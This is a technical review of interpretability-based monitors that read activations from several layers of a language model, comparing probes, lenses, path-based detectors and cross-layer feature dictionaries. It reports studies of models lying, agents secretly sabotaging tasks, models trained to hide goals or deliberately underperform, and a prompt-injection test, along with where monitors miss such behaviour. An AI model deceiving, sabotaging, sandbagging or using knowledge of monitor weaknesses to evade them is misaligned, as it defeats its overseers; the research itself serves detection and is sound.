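The flat transformer scored 0.003 higher than the other design in cross-validation and 0.009 lower on the test set. The standard deviation across cross-validation folds was 0.005 to 0.009, so neither design is clearly more accurate.

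The hierarchical transformer needs less computation, though. The flat design compares all 32 × 96 = 3,072 activations with one another, about 9.4 million pairs. The hierarchical one compares 96 tokens within each of 32 layers and then 32 summaries, about 296,000 pairs. In batches, the flat design took 5.6 milliseconds per answer and the hierarchical one took 2.6. Both times are negligible compared with the 4.3 seconds Llama took to write an answer.

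The first two rows of the table both average over tokens, so the gain of 0.063 on the test set comes from keeping the layers separate instead of blending them into one vector. The further gain of 0.051 from the hierarchical transformer is harder to explain, because that model both adds attention across layers and stops averaging the tokens before processing them. Salehmohamed and colleagues take the transformers' advantage as evidence that the signal is spread across layers. Better use of tokens could produce the same result, and the study doesn't include a transformer that reads the tokens of a single layer.

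### Evidence from image models

Research on vision transformers includes the comparison that these language-model studies lack. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds a token that summarises the whole image. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to nine such models on 20 datasets, including animals, road signs, satellite images and medical scans. They took the summary token's vector and the average of the patch vectors from each layer. They separately varied whether a probe read the last layer or all layers, and whether it used a linear classifier or attention.

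The table shows their gain in accuracy over an ordinary linear probe on the last layer's summary token, in percentage points, averaged across the 20 datasets.

| Layers read | Linear | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| All layers | 3.8 | 5.5 |

Reading all layers instead of only the last one added 3.7 points when both readers used attention. Among readers that used all layers, attention added 1.7 points, so most of the gain came from the extra layers.

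However, an attention probe that read every patch in the last layer gained 5.3 points, almost as much as attention over all layers. Reading more tokens and reading more layers seem to be partly interchangeable. The extra patches helped most on tasks that depend on detail, such as identifying aircraft or car models. They slightly lowered scores on a few datasets where the summary token was already good enough, whereas attention across layers did not lower the average score on any of the 20 datasets.

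Ciernik and colleagues found that intermediate layers alone can perform about as well as the last layer, so a baseline that used the best single layer for each dataset would probably close some of the gap with attention over all layers. Attention over all layers also gained 27 points on one dataset of house numbers, and without that dataset its average gain falls from 5.5 to 4.4 points.

The advantage of attention over a joint linear probe may also be smaller for monitors, which usually have two classes. The joint linear probe reduced accuracy on four datasets (pets, flowers, cars and aircraft), each with dozens or hundreds of classes. It needs a full set of weights for every class, so it overfits easily on such tasks. On the one two-class dataset, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue samples, the joint linear probe gained 5.3 points and attention only 2.9. Ciernik and colleagues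 attribute that result to overfitting by the attention probe.

### FIBS and its four designs

The largest test of these probes on a safety problem comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, who built a dataset called FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings). It has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and half of the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood, defined as a statement that the model itself believes to be false. The falsehood nearly always contradicts something earlier in the transcript, so the label doesn't depend on which model reads it.

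About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" added at the end. Both the original answer and the reply to the added question can be honest or deceptive, so a probe can't label the reply just by detecting that the model lied earlier. Another 18% come from models playing deception games, facing pressure to lie, or continuing a disreputable character's part. The rest cover special cases such as misreported tool results. An audit put the share of wrong labels at 0.74%.

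All four probe designs read the same six layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of the model's depth. The last column gives the number of weights for Qwen3.5-397B.

| Design | Tokens read | How it combines layers | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged linear probes | last token | averages six separately fitted outputs | 25,000 |
| Averaged small networks | last token | averages six separately fitted outputs | 6.3 million |
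| Covariance probe | last user and assistant turns | joins the layers at each token | 3.2 million |
| Axial probe | last user and assistant turns | attention across layers | 7.3 million |

The axial probe first shrinks each activation to 256 numbers and adds a learned vector that identifies the activation's layer. It then alternates between attention across tokens, in which each token can use only earlier ones, and attention across the six layers. After four rounds, it reads its score from an extra item at the last token.

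The covariance probe joins the six layers' activations at each token t and compresses them to 64 numbers, g(t). It then computes how these numbers vary together over the n tokens it reads, where ḡ is their average:

C = (1/n) Σ (g(t) − ḡ)(g(t) − ḡ)ᵀ

An average over tokens can miss such patterns. Suppose two tokens have two numbers each. If the tokens are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the two numbers rise and fall together, and their covariance is 1. If the tokens are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the covariance is −1. The average is (0, 0) in both cases. The probe's score is a linear function of learned features of the smoothed covariance matrix and of a separate average. Since each of the 64 numbers can mix several layers, the covariance can also capture relations between layers.

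Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on AI agents that carried out a task while secretly pursuing a second one, such as sending money to the wrong account. After each step, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user did not ask for. They filled in the reply first as "No." and then as "Yes." and used the difference between the probe's scores for the two replies. The main test, SHADE-Arena, had 14 scenarios and 700 runs for each of nine models.

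The four designs scored within 0.05 AUROC of each other on the larger models except Kimi K3, where the axial and covariance probes both reached 0.98, the averaged small networks 0.94, and the averaged linear probes 0.89. The gap on Kimi K3 was wider on a second benchmark, BashArena. The axial and covariance probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 there, whichever follow-up question they used, while the two averaging designs scored 0.73 to 0.85.

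This gap doesn't isolate the effect of fitting layers jointly, because the axial and covariance probes also read many tokens, while the averaging designs read one. On SHADE-Arena, switching from averaged linear probes to averaged small networks accounts for 0.05 of the 0.09 gap, even though the tokens and layers stay the same. The remaining 0.04 comes from some mixture of extra tokens, joint fitting and different architecture. All four designs read six layers, so comparing them cannot show whether six are better than one. Testing that would require a version of the axial probe that reads all the tokens but only one layer. A separate test of joint fitting would use six layers and only the last token.

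Training settings may have contributed too. Both averaging designs did best at the highest learning rate tried, and Hollinsworth and colleagues expect that a wider search would have improved them. On Kimi K3, the small networks used settings chosen for another model and reached a validation AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.946 for the best settings tried on Kimi K3 itself.

Kimi K3 also differs from the other models in that its chat format keeps the reasoning from earlier turns. The team tested whether this explains the gap on Kimi K3 by keeping the reasoning for the Nemotron-3 models as well, but the axial and covariance probes did not come out ahead there. The reason for the gap is still unclear.

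On held-out examples from FIBS, the joint designs had a much clearer lead. With Qwen3.5-397B, the axial and covariance probes reached 0.998 and 0.997, while the small networks averaged 0.956 and the linear probes 0.925 across single layers, before the layers were combined. Most of that lead disappeared on SHADE-Arena, where the designs were within 0.05 of one another. Part of what the larger probes learned was probably specific to the training data.

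At a 1% false positive rate on SHADE-Arena, no design caught the most sabotage on every model. The covariance probe did best on four of the five Qwen models. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, the averaged linear probes caught more than any other detector, including the more complex designs.

The choice between a probe and a text monitor made a bigger difference. For Qwen3.5-397B on BashArena, the covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.980 and a monitor based on Claude Haiku 5.5 had 0.976, but at a 1% false positive rate the probe caught 73% of the sabotage steps and the monitor caught 35%. On the three largest models, scores on SHADE-Arena also kept rising as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts.

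Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on lies that nobody could detect from the text alone. In one test, they recorded a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then used a hint to push it towards a different answer. The probe had to classify whether the new answer matched the model's original belief. The axial and covariance probes consistently beat the averaging designs on this test. In another test, on false statements about politically sensitive topics in China, all four designs scored at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest.

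A third test used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The axial probe's median AUROC was 0.908. Comparing how likely the model was to say "Yes" or "No" when asked about its answer gave 0.913, so the probe added little on this test. The probe did worst, at 0.63, on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. To find out why, the team examined that model with an activation oracle, a different kind of reader, and concluded that the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal in that context. After they put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation, the probe's AUROC on that model rose to 0.93.

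### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary words. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* uses one, for example, to recover a secret word from a model that hints at the word but never states it. The same oracle can answer many questions, whereas a probe needs new labelled data for each property.

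A standard oracle receives activations from one layer at a time. Training covers several depths, but each example comes from only one of them. In a small solo project, a researcher built multi-layer oracles from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each combination of layer and token. At each placeholder, the researcher adds the target model's activation v to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

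h′ = h + |h|·v/|v|

The oracle can then use its ordinary attention to draw on any of the layers when it answers. As with CLAP, the weight on each layer can depend on the input, but here it can also depend on the question.

The researcher tested the oracles on seven classification tasks that were not in the training data, giving them activations from a single token near the end of each text. With the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy was about 65% for the single-layer oracle, 72% for the three-layer oracle and 74% to 76% for the six-layer oracle. On tasks from the training data, the oracles performed about equally well.

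Most of the improvement came on questions about simple properties of the text, such as whether it was in English or whether a sentence was about one person. Accuracy on these rose from about 60% to between 80% and 90%. The researcher points out that a model may compute such features in early layers, where an oracle reading the middle of the model would miss them. If so, reading one earlier layer might work as well as reading six layers. The researcher suggests training a single-layer oracle on early layers to check this, but did not examine which layers the multi-layer oracle used.

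Misplaced layers may not be the whole explanation. A linear probe can probably identify the language of a text at many depths, so a single-layer oracle that often gets it wrong may be failing to use information it already has. Several layers give the oracle several versions of the same information, and it may be able to use one of them better. Reading more layers would then help by compensating for a weakness in the oracle, and the improvement would not be evidence of a signal that exists only across layers.

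Training data also differed between the versions. The six-layer oracle's gain ranged from 8.7 to 11.4 points depending on how many times the researcher resampled token positions for each training example. Extra data can't explain the result, because even the six-layer versions with the fewest training examples, about 400,000, did better than the single-layer oracle, which had a million.

Neither version is reliable enough to use as a monitor yet. In one test, adding "Hi" before a question about whether a model gave harmful information changed the oracle's answer from yes to no. Reading six layers also makes the activation part of the oracle's input six times as long. Each answer requires running a second language model, which takes far more compute than any of the probes above.

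## Monitors that use the change from one layer to the next

The probes described so far take in activations from several layers and must learn any relation between them in training. Other detectors first calculate how the activation changes from layer to layer. They treat a text's activations as a path from the first layer to the last and look for a signal in the direction, length or angle of its steps. If some sign of deception or hallucination can be found only by comparing layers, these detectors should be well suited to finding it.

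### Differences, lengths and angles

A joint linear probe can already subtract one layer from another, as in the earlier two-layer example. Applying weights v to the change between layers 10 and 20 is the same as applying v to layer 20 and −v to layer 10, so a linear detector built on differences cannot find anything that a joint linear probe cannot.

Using differences can still make training easier. Suppose one coordinate has a correlation of 0.9 between two layers, and a researcher scales every input to unit variance. The difference between the layers then has a variance of only 0.2, so scaling it to unit variance multiplies it by 2.24. To match a weight of 1 in the difference probe, the joint probe needs weights of 2.24 and −2.24. The usual penalty on squared weights is then ten times as large for the joint probe, which could matter when there are few labels and the penalty is strong.

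Lengths and angles discard some information that a joint linear probe can use. If a model adds 1 to a coordinate for deceptive texts and subtracts 1 for honest ones, the probe can separate them, but the step has the same length in both cases. Lengths and angles are also nonlinear, so the probe cannot compute them. If the model instead moves the activations by a distance of 2 for deceptive texts and 1 for honest texts, each time in a random direction, only the length separates them.

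### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A language model makes its prediction by normalising the final activation and multiplying it by the readout matrix, W. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same operation to an earlier layer:

q(l) = softmax( norm(h(l))·W )

This gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped all the remaining layers.

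Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens works poorly on several models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often just the input token. One reason is that different layers represent the same features differently, while W suits only the last layer. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned matrix A(l) and offset b(l) at each layer:

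q(l) = softmax( norm(A(l)·h(l) + b(l))·W )

Training minimises the KL divergence between this prediction and the model's final prediction, so the objective is global and needs no labels, like the output loss for sparse autoencoders.

Belrose and colleagues used the sequence of predictions to detect prompt injections, inputs that try to override a model's instructions. They gave Pythia 12B nine sets of questions, with and without a message telling it to ignore its other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the log-probability of each possible answer at every layer, then fitted outlier detectors to the values from normal prompts only.

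The table shows AUROC for one of these detectors, the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated an example is from its nearest neighbours. The baseline applies a variant of the Mahalanobis distance to the middle layer's activation. This distance measures how far an activation lies from the average of normal activations, relative to how much normal activations vary in each direction.

| Input to the detector | Five easiest tasks | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MC TACO | SciQ | Average of all nine |
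|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned-lens path | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Logit-lens path | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Middle layer only | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The tuned lens clearly improved on the logit lens, but the single middle layer did at least as well on eight of the nine tasks. Every attack used nearly the same sentence, so a simple text filter would have caught them all. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the path with the single-layer approach, since the path covers every layer but reduces each one to a few numbers. They did not test a joint detector on the activations of several layers.

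Later detectors based on the logit lens have done poorly at finding hallucinations. DoLa, a method for improving generated text, compares the predictions of an early and a late layer. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested it as a detector on Llama-3.3-70B and reports AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.62 on six datasets. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on logit-lens features and got 0.680, compared with 0.952 for their regularised probe at the best layer.

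### The ICR Probe

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, measure what each layer's update adds to the residual stream. ICR stands for "information contribution to residual stream". For token i at one layer, the calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the activation before the layer from the activation after it, to get the update u.
2. For every token j in the context, compute p(j) = u·h(j) / |h(i)|, and use a softmax to turn these values into a probability distribution P.
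3. Average the layer's attention scores over its heads and turn them into a second distribution, A.
4. Keep the 20 tokens with the most attention and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P and A.

With M = (P + A)/2, the score is

ICR = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(A, M)

Suppose the context has three tokens and attention gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The score is 0 if P has the same values, and 0.37 bits if P is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention drives the update, and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward network does.

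The ICR Probe is a small neural network trained to detect hallucinations from one number per layer, the average of that layer's scores over the answer's tokens. Across three models and four datasets, its AUROC averaged 0.788, compared with 0.763 for SAPLMA, a small neural network that reads one layer's activation. The ICR Probe had the highest score in 10 of the 12 model-dataset pairs, but it did not always transfer well between datasets. On Llama-3, a version trained on one question set, SQuAD, scored only 0.57 on another, TriviaQA.

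With Qwen2.5 on the HaluEval dataset, the probe that used every layer's ICR score had an AUROC of 0.800, compared with 0.769 for the best single layer's score. The ICR score compresses each layer heavily, so this result doesn't show that a probe on whole activations from several layers would beat a probe on the whole activation from one layer.

Zhang and colleagues do not report which layer SAPLMA read or how strongly they regularised it, and they did not test a joint linear probe. Regularisation alone could account for most of the ICR Probe's lead over SAPLMA. In a test by Lee and colleagues on instruction-tuned models, a stronger penalty raised the best-layer probe's score from 0.935 to 0.957, a gain nearly as large as that lead.

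Lee and colleagues also tested the ICR Probe itself, which averaged only 0.578. This result probably understates how well the probe works in its intended setting, because Zhang and colleagues designed it for answers that the model generates, and Lee and colleagues used datasets that supply the answers.

The ICR score depends on attention and on other tokens' activations, so a joint linear probe on one token can't reproduce it. The score may therefore contain information that the probe lacks. One could test this by adding the score to a well-regularised probe and measuring the gain, as in Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing.

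### Chain-of-embedding

Another approach measures the shape of the path and needs no labels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average the activations over an answer's tokens at each layer. With θ for the angle between two activations and L for the number of layers, they compute

length = (1/L) Σ |h(l+1) − h(l)| / |h(L) − h(0)|

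angle = (1/L) Σ θ(h(l), h(l+1)) / θ(h(0), h(L))

A two-step path from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 4) has steps of 3 and 4 and a direct distance of 5, so its normalized length is 7/(2 × 5) = 0.7. A straight two-step path would have a normalized length of 0.5.

In Qwen2-7B, correct answers had longer paths and smaller angles than incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues combined the two measures in two ways. One subtracts the angle from the length. The other treats each step as a complex number, with the step's length as its magnitude and the angle as its argument, then averages these numbers and takes the magnitude of the average. The table shows AUROC for detecting correct answers, averaged over seven models, alongside the best of ten other label-free methods.

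| Domain | Best other method | Length minus angle | Complex number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.661 | 0.694 | 0.752 |
| Reasoning | 0.552 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| Knowledge | 0.561 | 0.637 | 0.639 |
| Understanding | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.650 |

These scores are higher than those of the other label-free methods but low for a monitor. They can also depend heavily on how the measures are combined. On mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, the first combination scored 0.384 and the second 0.772.

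A developer without labels must also decide in advance whether a longer or sharper path means a worse answer. HalluShift, which uses the angle between two layers, scored 0.31 on one of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's datasets and would have scored 0.69 with the sign reversed.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with a probe that uses labels, from an earlier system called ITI. On TruthfulQA, where the probe was trained, it scored 0.835 and the complex-number score reached 0.747. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the probe fell to 0.460 while chain-of-embedding scored 0.750. This is good evidence that the shape of the path transfers better than a probe trained on factual misconceptions. The comparison doesn't show how a probe trained on mathematics would do, and it didn't include a joint probe.

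Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on a related set of 12 features, which describe how the activation's length changes with depth. It scored 0.773, again well below their best-layer probe.

### Differences compared with the activations themselves

*PARALLAX* tests differences most directly. Its probe, DRIFT, averages the activations over an answer's tokens at four layers between 60% and 85% of the model's depth. For each of the six pairs of layers, it computes the full difference between the two averaged activations, the length of that difference, and the cosine similarity between the two. These are the inputs to a regularised logistic regression. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared DRIFT with a joint linear probe on the activations themselves and with a logistic regression on one layer chosen by cross-validation. The table shows average AUROC over 12 models.

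| Probe | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT (differences) | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| Joint linear probe | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| One layer | 0.706 | 0.879 |

On TruthfulQA, the joint probe beat DRIFT on all 12 models, even though it used only three of DRIFT's four layers, according to the paper's methods section. DRIFT probably does worse because subtraction removes whatever the layers share, including any signal that was added before 60% depth and didn't change afterward. The added lengths and cosines evidently did not make up for that loss.

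The comparison between one layer and several is less clear. Most of the joint probe's lead on TruthfulQA comes from one model, Qwen3-32B, and without that model the averages are 0.709 and 0.706. The one-layer probe also used only the last token, while the other two averaged over the whole answer. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, all three probes scored slightly below 0.5 with Llama-3.3-70B, so this dataset doesn't help compare them.

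Lee and colleagues tested differences between adjacent layers and got 0.810, also well below the best single layer. The low score more likely comes from fitting too many weights, as with their joint probe on three layers, than from a lack of information. The differences up to layer l add up to h(l) − h(0), so a linear probe that gives them all the same weights nearly reproduces a probe on layer l.

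*Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) compares training the same LSTM, a nonlinear network that reads a sequence one item at a time, on activations and on the changes between them from one layer to the next. When the training data was ARC-Challenge, the LSTM trained on activations did slightly better on other datasets on average. When it was OpenQA, the one trained on changes did much better. The researchers attribute this to OpenQA's prompts, which usually include a factual paragraph whose wording the LSTM can learn to rely on. Using changes may therefore help under some distribution shifts by removing features that stay constant across layers.

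### When a model reverses true and false

In at least one plausible case, the path across layers would reveal something that no linear probe could. *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared the direction that separates true from false statements when a model is honest with the same direction when a prompt tells it to lie. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, then perpendicular, and almost opposite by the late layers. The model seems to retrieve the fact first and then reverse it.

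Suppose one coordinate at an early layer is t, which is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. At a late layer, the same coordinate is t if the model is honest and −t if it is lying. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the coordinate is positive half the time at each layer, whether the model is honest or lying, so neither a one-layer probe nor a joint linear probe on the two values can detect lying. But the coordinate stays the same between the layers in an honest run and changes by 2 in a lying run, so the size of the change detects lying perfectly.

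Simpler signals may be available. Yang and colleagues also computed the difference between the average activations in the honest and lying conditions. The paths of individual runs began to separate around layer 9, and a linear probe on one layer could use that difference too. A reversal would be more useful for monitoring if a model lied without producing these simpler signals.

The reversal also appeared when the model agreed with a user's false opinion and when it described a scene from another person's viewpoint, so it isn't specific to deception. It did not appear for hallucinations, where true and false answers were already harder to separate. Most path-based detectors target hallucination, which may be the wrong application for them.

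To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues copied the outputs of attention heads from lying runs into honest runs. Copying from a handful of heads in the middle layers shifted both the answer and the direction, while copying from randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the lie and the reversal share a cause, not that the reversal produces the lie.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

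Paul Christiano proposed the problem of mechanistic anomaly detection, which is to notice when a model reaches its output through an unusual internal process. The developer has examples of normal behaviour but no labelled anomalies.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, studied this with "quirky" models. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer accurately when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They fitted detectors to easy questions with names from the first group, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups.

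An earlier version of their method resembled the tuned lens. It trained a probe at each layer to predict the model's answer, then looked for unusual sequences of predictions. That method did much worse once the researchers varied the names, so they compared three other kinds of input:

- activations from the residual stream
- attribution, which uses gradients to estimate how the final answer would change if an attention head's output were replaced, for example with its average
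- probe shift, which compares that estimated effect on the final answer with the effect on a probe at an intermediate layer

The table shows the best average AUROC for each input. Detectors in the last column could also use unlabelled statistics from the test data.

| Input | Normal examples only | With test-set statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.871 | 0.936 |
| Attribution | 0.852 | 0.840 |
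| Probe shift | 0.853 | 0.864 |
| Activations and attribution | 0.850 | not reported |
| Activations and probe shift | 0.854 | not reported |

Activations were the most accurate on average, and adding either of the other inputs did not help. Results differed widely between datasets, though. With the Mahalanobis distance, activations scored at least 0.988 on all but three datasets. On one of those three, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, attribution did notably better. No method worked reliably on the other two. Probe shift was less sensitive to the choice of layer, which is useful when a developer has no labelled anomalies to guide that choice.

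EleutherAI also compared scoring each layer separately with joining the layers' features before scoring. The results cover attribution and probe shift, not activations. Joining lowered AUROC by 0.011 to 0.050 in three of the four comparisons and raised it by 0.004 in the other. One likely reason is that the Mahalanobis distance requires estimating how all the features vary together, which gets harder as the number of features grows.

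The study includes neither a supervised probe at the best layer nor a supervised joint probe. Both would need labelled anomalies, so they would not be alternatives to the detectors, but they would help show how much signal the detectors miss.

### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracks a probe's score across tokens instead of layers, but its design is still useful. It compares the full sequence of scores with a baseline that uses only the final score. Both come from the same trained probe, so the two methods differ only in whether they use the sequence.

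A comparison across layers would follow the same rules as a fair test of averaged against joint probes, with the model, tokens, labels, test sets and available layers held fixed and each penalty tuned separately. The detectors would be:

1. a regularised linear probe on the best single layer
2. an average of separate probes, such as LayerMix
3. a joint linear probe on the activations
4. a joint linear probe on the first of these activations and the changes between successive layers
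5. the third probe with path lengths and angles added
6. a small neural network on the best single layer

The third and fourth detectors receive the same information, because adding the changes back to the first activation recovers all the others. Any difference in their performance would come from how easily training finds good weights. If the fifth beat the third, the shape of the path would contain something that a joint linear probe can't detect. The fifth would also have to beat the sixth, since a nonlinear probe might find the same signal in one layer.

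## Feature dictionaries fitted to one layer, to many, or to the model's output

A monitor can also read activations indirectly, through a dictionary of features that a sparse autoencoder learned without labels. The choice of objective matters more here than for a probe, because a monitor that reads only the features can't recover anything the dictionary left out. Similarly, a late block in a greedily trained network can't recover information that earlier blocks discarded.

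### What the standard loss keeps

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths z, then rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(W·h + b)

ĥ = D·z + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and there are usually many times more features than entries in h. With the columns of D scaled to length 1, the standard loss is

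loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second keeps most features at zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest entries of z, but the objective is layer-local either way.

Squared error favours large features, whether or not they are useful. Suppose a text's topic contributes a variance of 100 to the activations and deception contributes 1. A dictionary that captures topic but not deception still explains 99% of the variance. A probe on the activations can detect deception by giving that small component a large weight, but a probe on the dictionary's features can't, because none of them represents deception. InfoPro used a reconstruction term to stop blocks from discarding information, but a dictionary with only a few active features per token has to discard some.

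### A feature spread over two layers

Suppose a feature has the same strength a at two consecutive layers, λ is 2, and no other feature is active. At each layer, the autoencoder sets z to minimise (a − z)² + 2z, which gives z = a − 1 if a is above 1, and zero otherwise.

If a is 3, both autoencoders learn the feature, so a developer gets two dictionary entries for it. If a is 0.9, neither learns it, because the penalty at each layer outweighs the gain in accuracy.

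A dictionary trained on both layers at once can replace the two entries with one. It also learns the weak feature if its penalty uses the length of the joined vector, because the feature's strength is then 0.9 × √2 ≈ 1.27, which is above the threshold. If the penalty instead adds the lengths at the two layers, the calculation is the same as for separate autoencoders, and the joint dictionary misses the feature too.

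The wider objectives differ in what each feature reads and in what the dictionary has to reproduce:

| Dictionary | What a feature reads | What the dictionary must reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | one layer | that layer's activation |
| Multi-layer autoencoder | any one layer at a time, with the same weights | the activation it has just read |
| Crosscoder | all layers together | the activations of all layers |
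| Cross-layer transcoder | one layer | the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones |
| End-to-end autoencoder | one layer | the model's next-token probabilities |

### One autoencoder shared by all layers

The simplest extension is to train one autoencoder on activations from every layer, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, did this with a version that keeps the 32 largest features. Later layers have larger activations and would dominate a plain squared error, so they divided the error by the variance:

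loss = |h − ĥ|² / Var(h)

The training objective also includes a small term that revives features that have stopped activating. This objective is only partly global. The layers share weights, so they influence one another during training, but the dictionary never combines two layers to detect a feature.

Training the shared dictionary takes about as much compute as training a separate autoencoder for every layer on the same text, and the error is similar. The shared dictionary left 8% to 11% of the variance unexplained in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, 21% in Gemma 2 2B, and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B.

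A dictionary fitted to many layers lets a developer follow one feature through the network. Lawson and colleagues found that, over 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but for any single token a feature was usually active at just one. The variance in layer for a given feature and token was only about 1% to 10% of that feature's variance over all tokens. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream preserves information.

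One likely reason is that the shared dictionary identifies a feature by its direction. If the direction rotates from layer to layer, as Nordby and colleagues found for deception, one feature will look like several. Lawson and colleagues found few pairs of features with similar directions when they checked for duplicates, but this check would miss rotated copies. They also used the tuned lens to translate every layer's activations into the final layer's basis, which made activity on a single token somewhat less concentrated in one layer but didn't change the overall result.

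### Crosscoders

A crosscoder lets a feature have a different direction at each layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define it by

f = ReLU( Σₗ W(l)·h(l) + b )

ĥ(l) = D(l)·f + c(l)

loss = Σₗ |h(l) − ĥ(l)|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₗ |Dᵢ(l)|

A crosscoder uses one set of feature strengths f to reconstruct every layer. The sum inside the ReLU has the same form as a joint linear probe, so a crosscoder feature could in principle cancel noise that two layers share. The penalty adds up the lengths of each feature's decoder vectors across layers, which makes the loss comparable with that of separate autoencoders. Because of this penalty, the crosscoder would also miss the weak feature in the example above.

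Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two features persist through five layers and combine at the middle layer into a third, which persists through the last layer. Separate autoencoders for each layer would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 dictionary entries, while an ideal crosscoder would need three.

They then trained crosscoders on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared them with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. But each crosscoder feature has weights at all 18 layers, so training it takes 18 times as much compute as training an autoencoder feature. With large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the autoencoders to reach the same loss. It was clearly better at describing the whole model with few active features, because it didn't count the same feature again at every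 layer.

When each feature was restricted to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss changed steadily as the window grew from one layer to all of them. No small window gave most of the benefit of using every layer, so the restriction didn't improve the trade-off.

Most of the crosscoder's features were strongest at one layer and faded gradually on either side, and their directions drifted even where they stayed strong. Lindsey and colleagues measured this from the weights that write to each layer, which don't show where a feature gets its information. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured that separately. They set one layer's activation to zero at the crosscoder's input and recorded the average relative change S(l) in a feature's strength. The feature's functional coherence is

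coherence = Σₗ S(l) / maxₗ S(l)

With eight layers, the coherence ranges from 1, when only one layer matters, to 8, when all matter equally. If removing one layer changes the feature by 80%, another by 40% and the other six by 10% each, the coherence is (0.8 + 0.4 + 6 × 0.1)/0.8 = 2.25.

Standard crosscoders averaged only about 2, although the same measure gave more than 7 for their output weights. A typical feature therefore writes to nearly all the layers but reads mainly from one or two. The loss does not discourage this, and activations in neighbouring layers are so similar that one layer is often enough to predict the rest. A global loss can therefore still produce features that depend on very few layers.

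Demou and colleagues made two changes to spread the dependence. They built the weights for all layers and features from a shared set of small matrices. During training, they also hid each layer from the encoder with 5% probability, so about a third of tokens lost at least one layer, while still requiring the dictionary to rebuild all eight. On Pythia-410M, the two changes together roughly doubled coherence, but either one alone hardly affected it.

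### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder predicts what a feed-forward network will output from what goes into it. Researchers use transcoders to trace how features cause one another, which is harder with autoencoders because they describe a layer's state without describing its computation. In the cross-layer version from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a feature reads the residual stream x at one layer and helps predict the feed-forward output y at that layer and all later ones:

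a(l) = JumpReLU( W(l)·x(l) )

ŷ(l) = Σ D(k→l)·a(k), summed over layers k ≤ l

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The loss is

loss = Σₗ |ŷ(l) − y(l)|² + λ Σ tanh( c·|Dᵢ|·aᵢ )

where the last sum runs over all features, |Dᵢ| is the length of all of feature i's output vectors joined together, and c is a constant.

The main gain from a cross-layer transcoder is shorter explanations. Ameisen and colleagues measured the average number of steps from the prompt to the answer in a graph of active features. On one prompt about capital cities, the average was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. On another prompt, the share of influence on the answer that ran entirely through features, rather than through unexplained error, was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with the separate ones.

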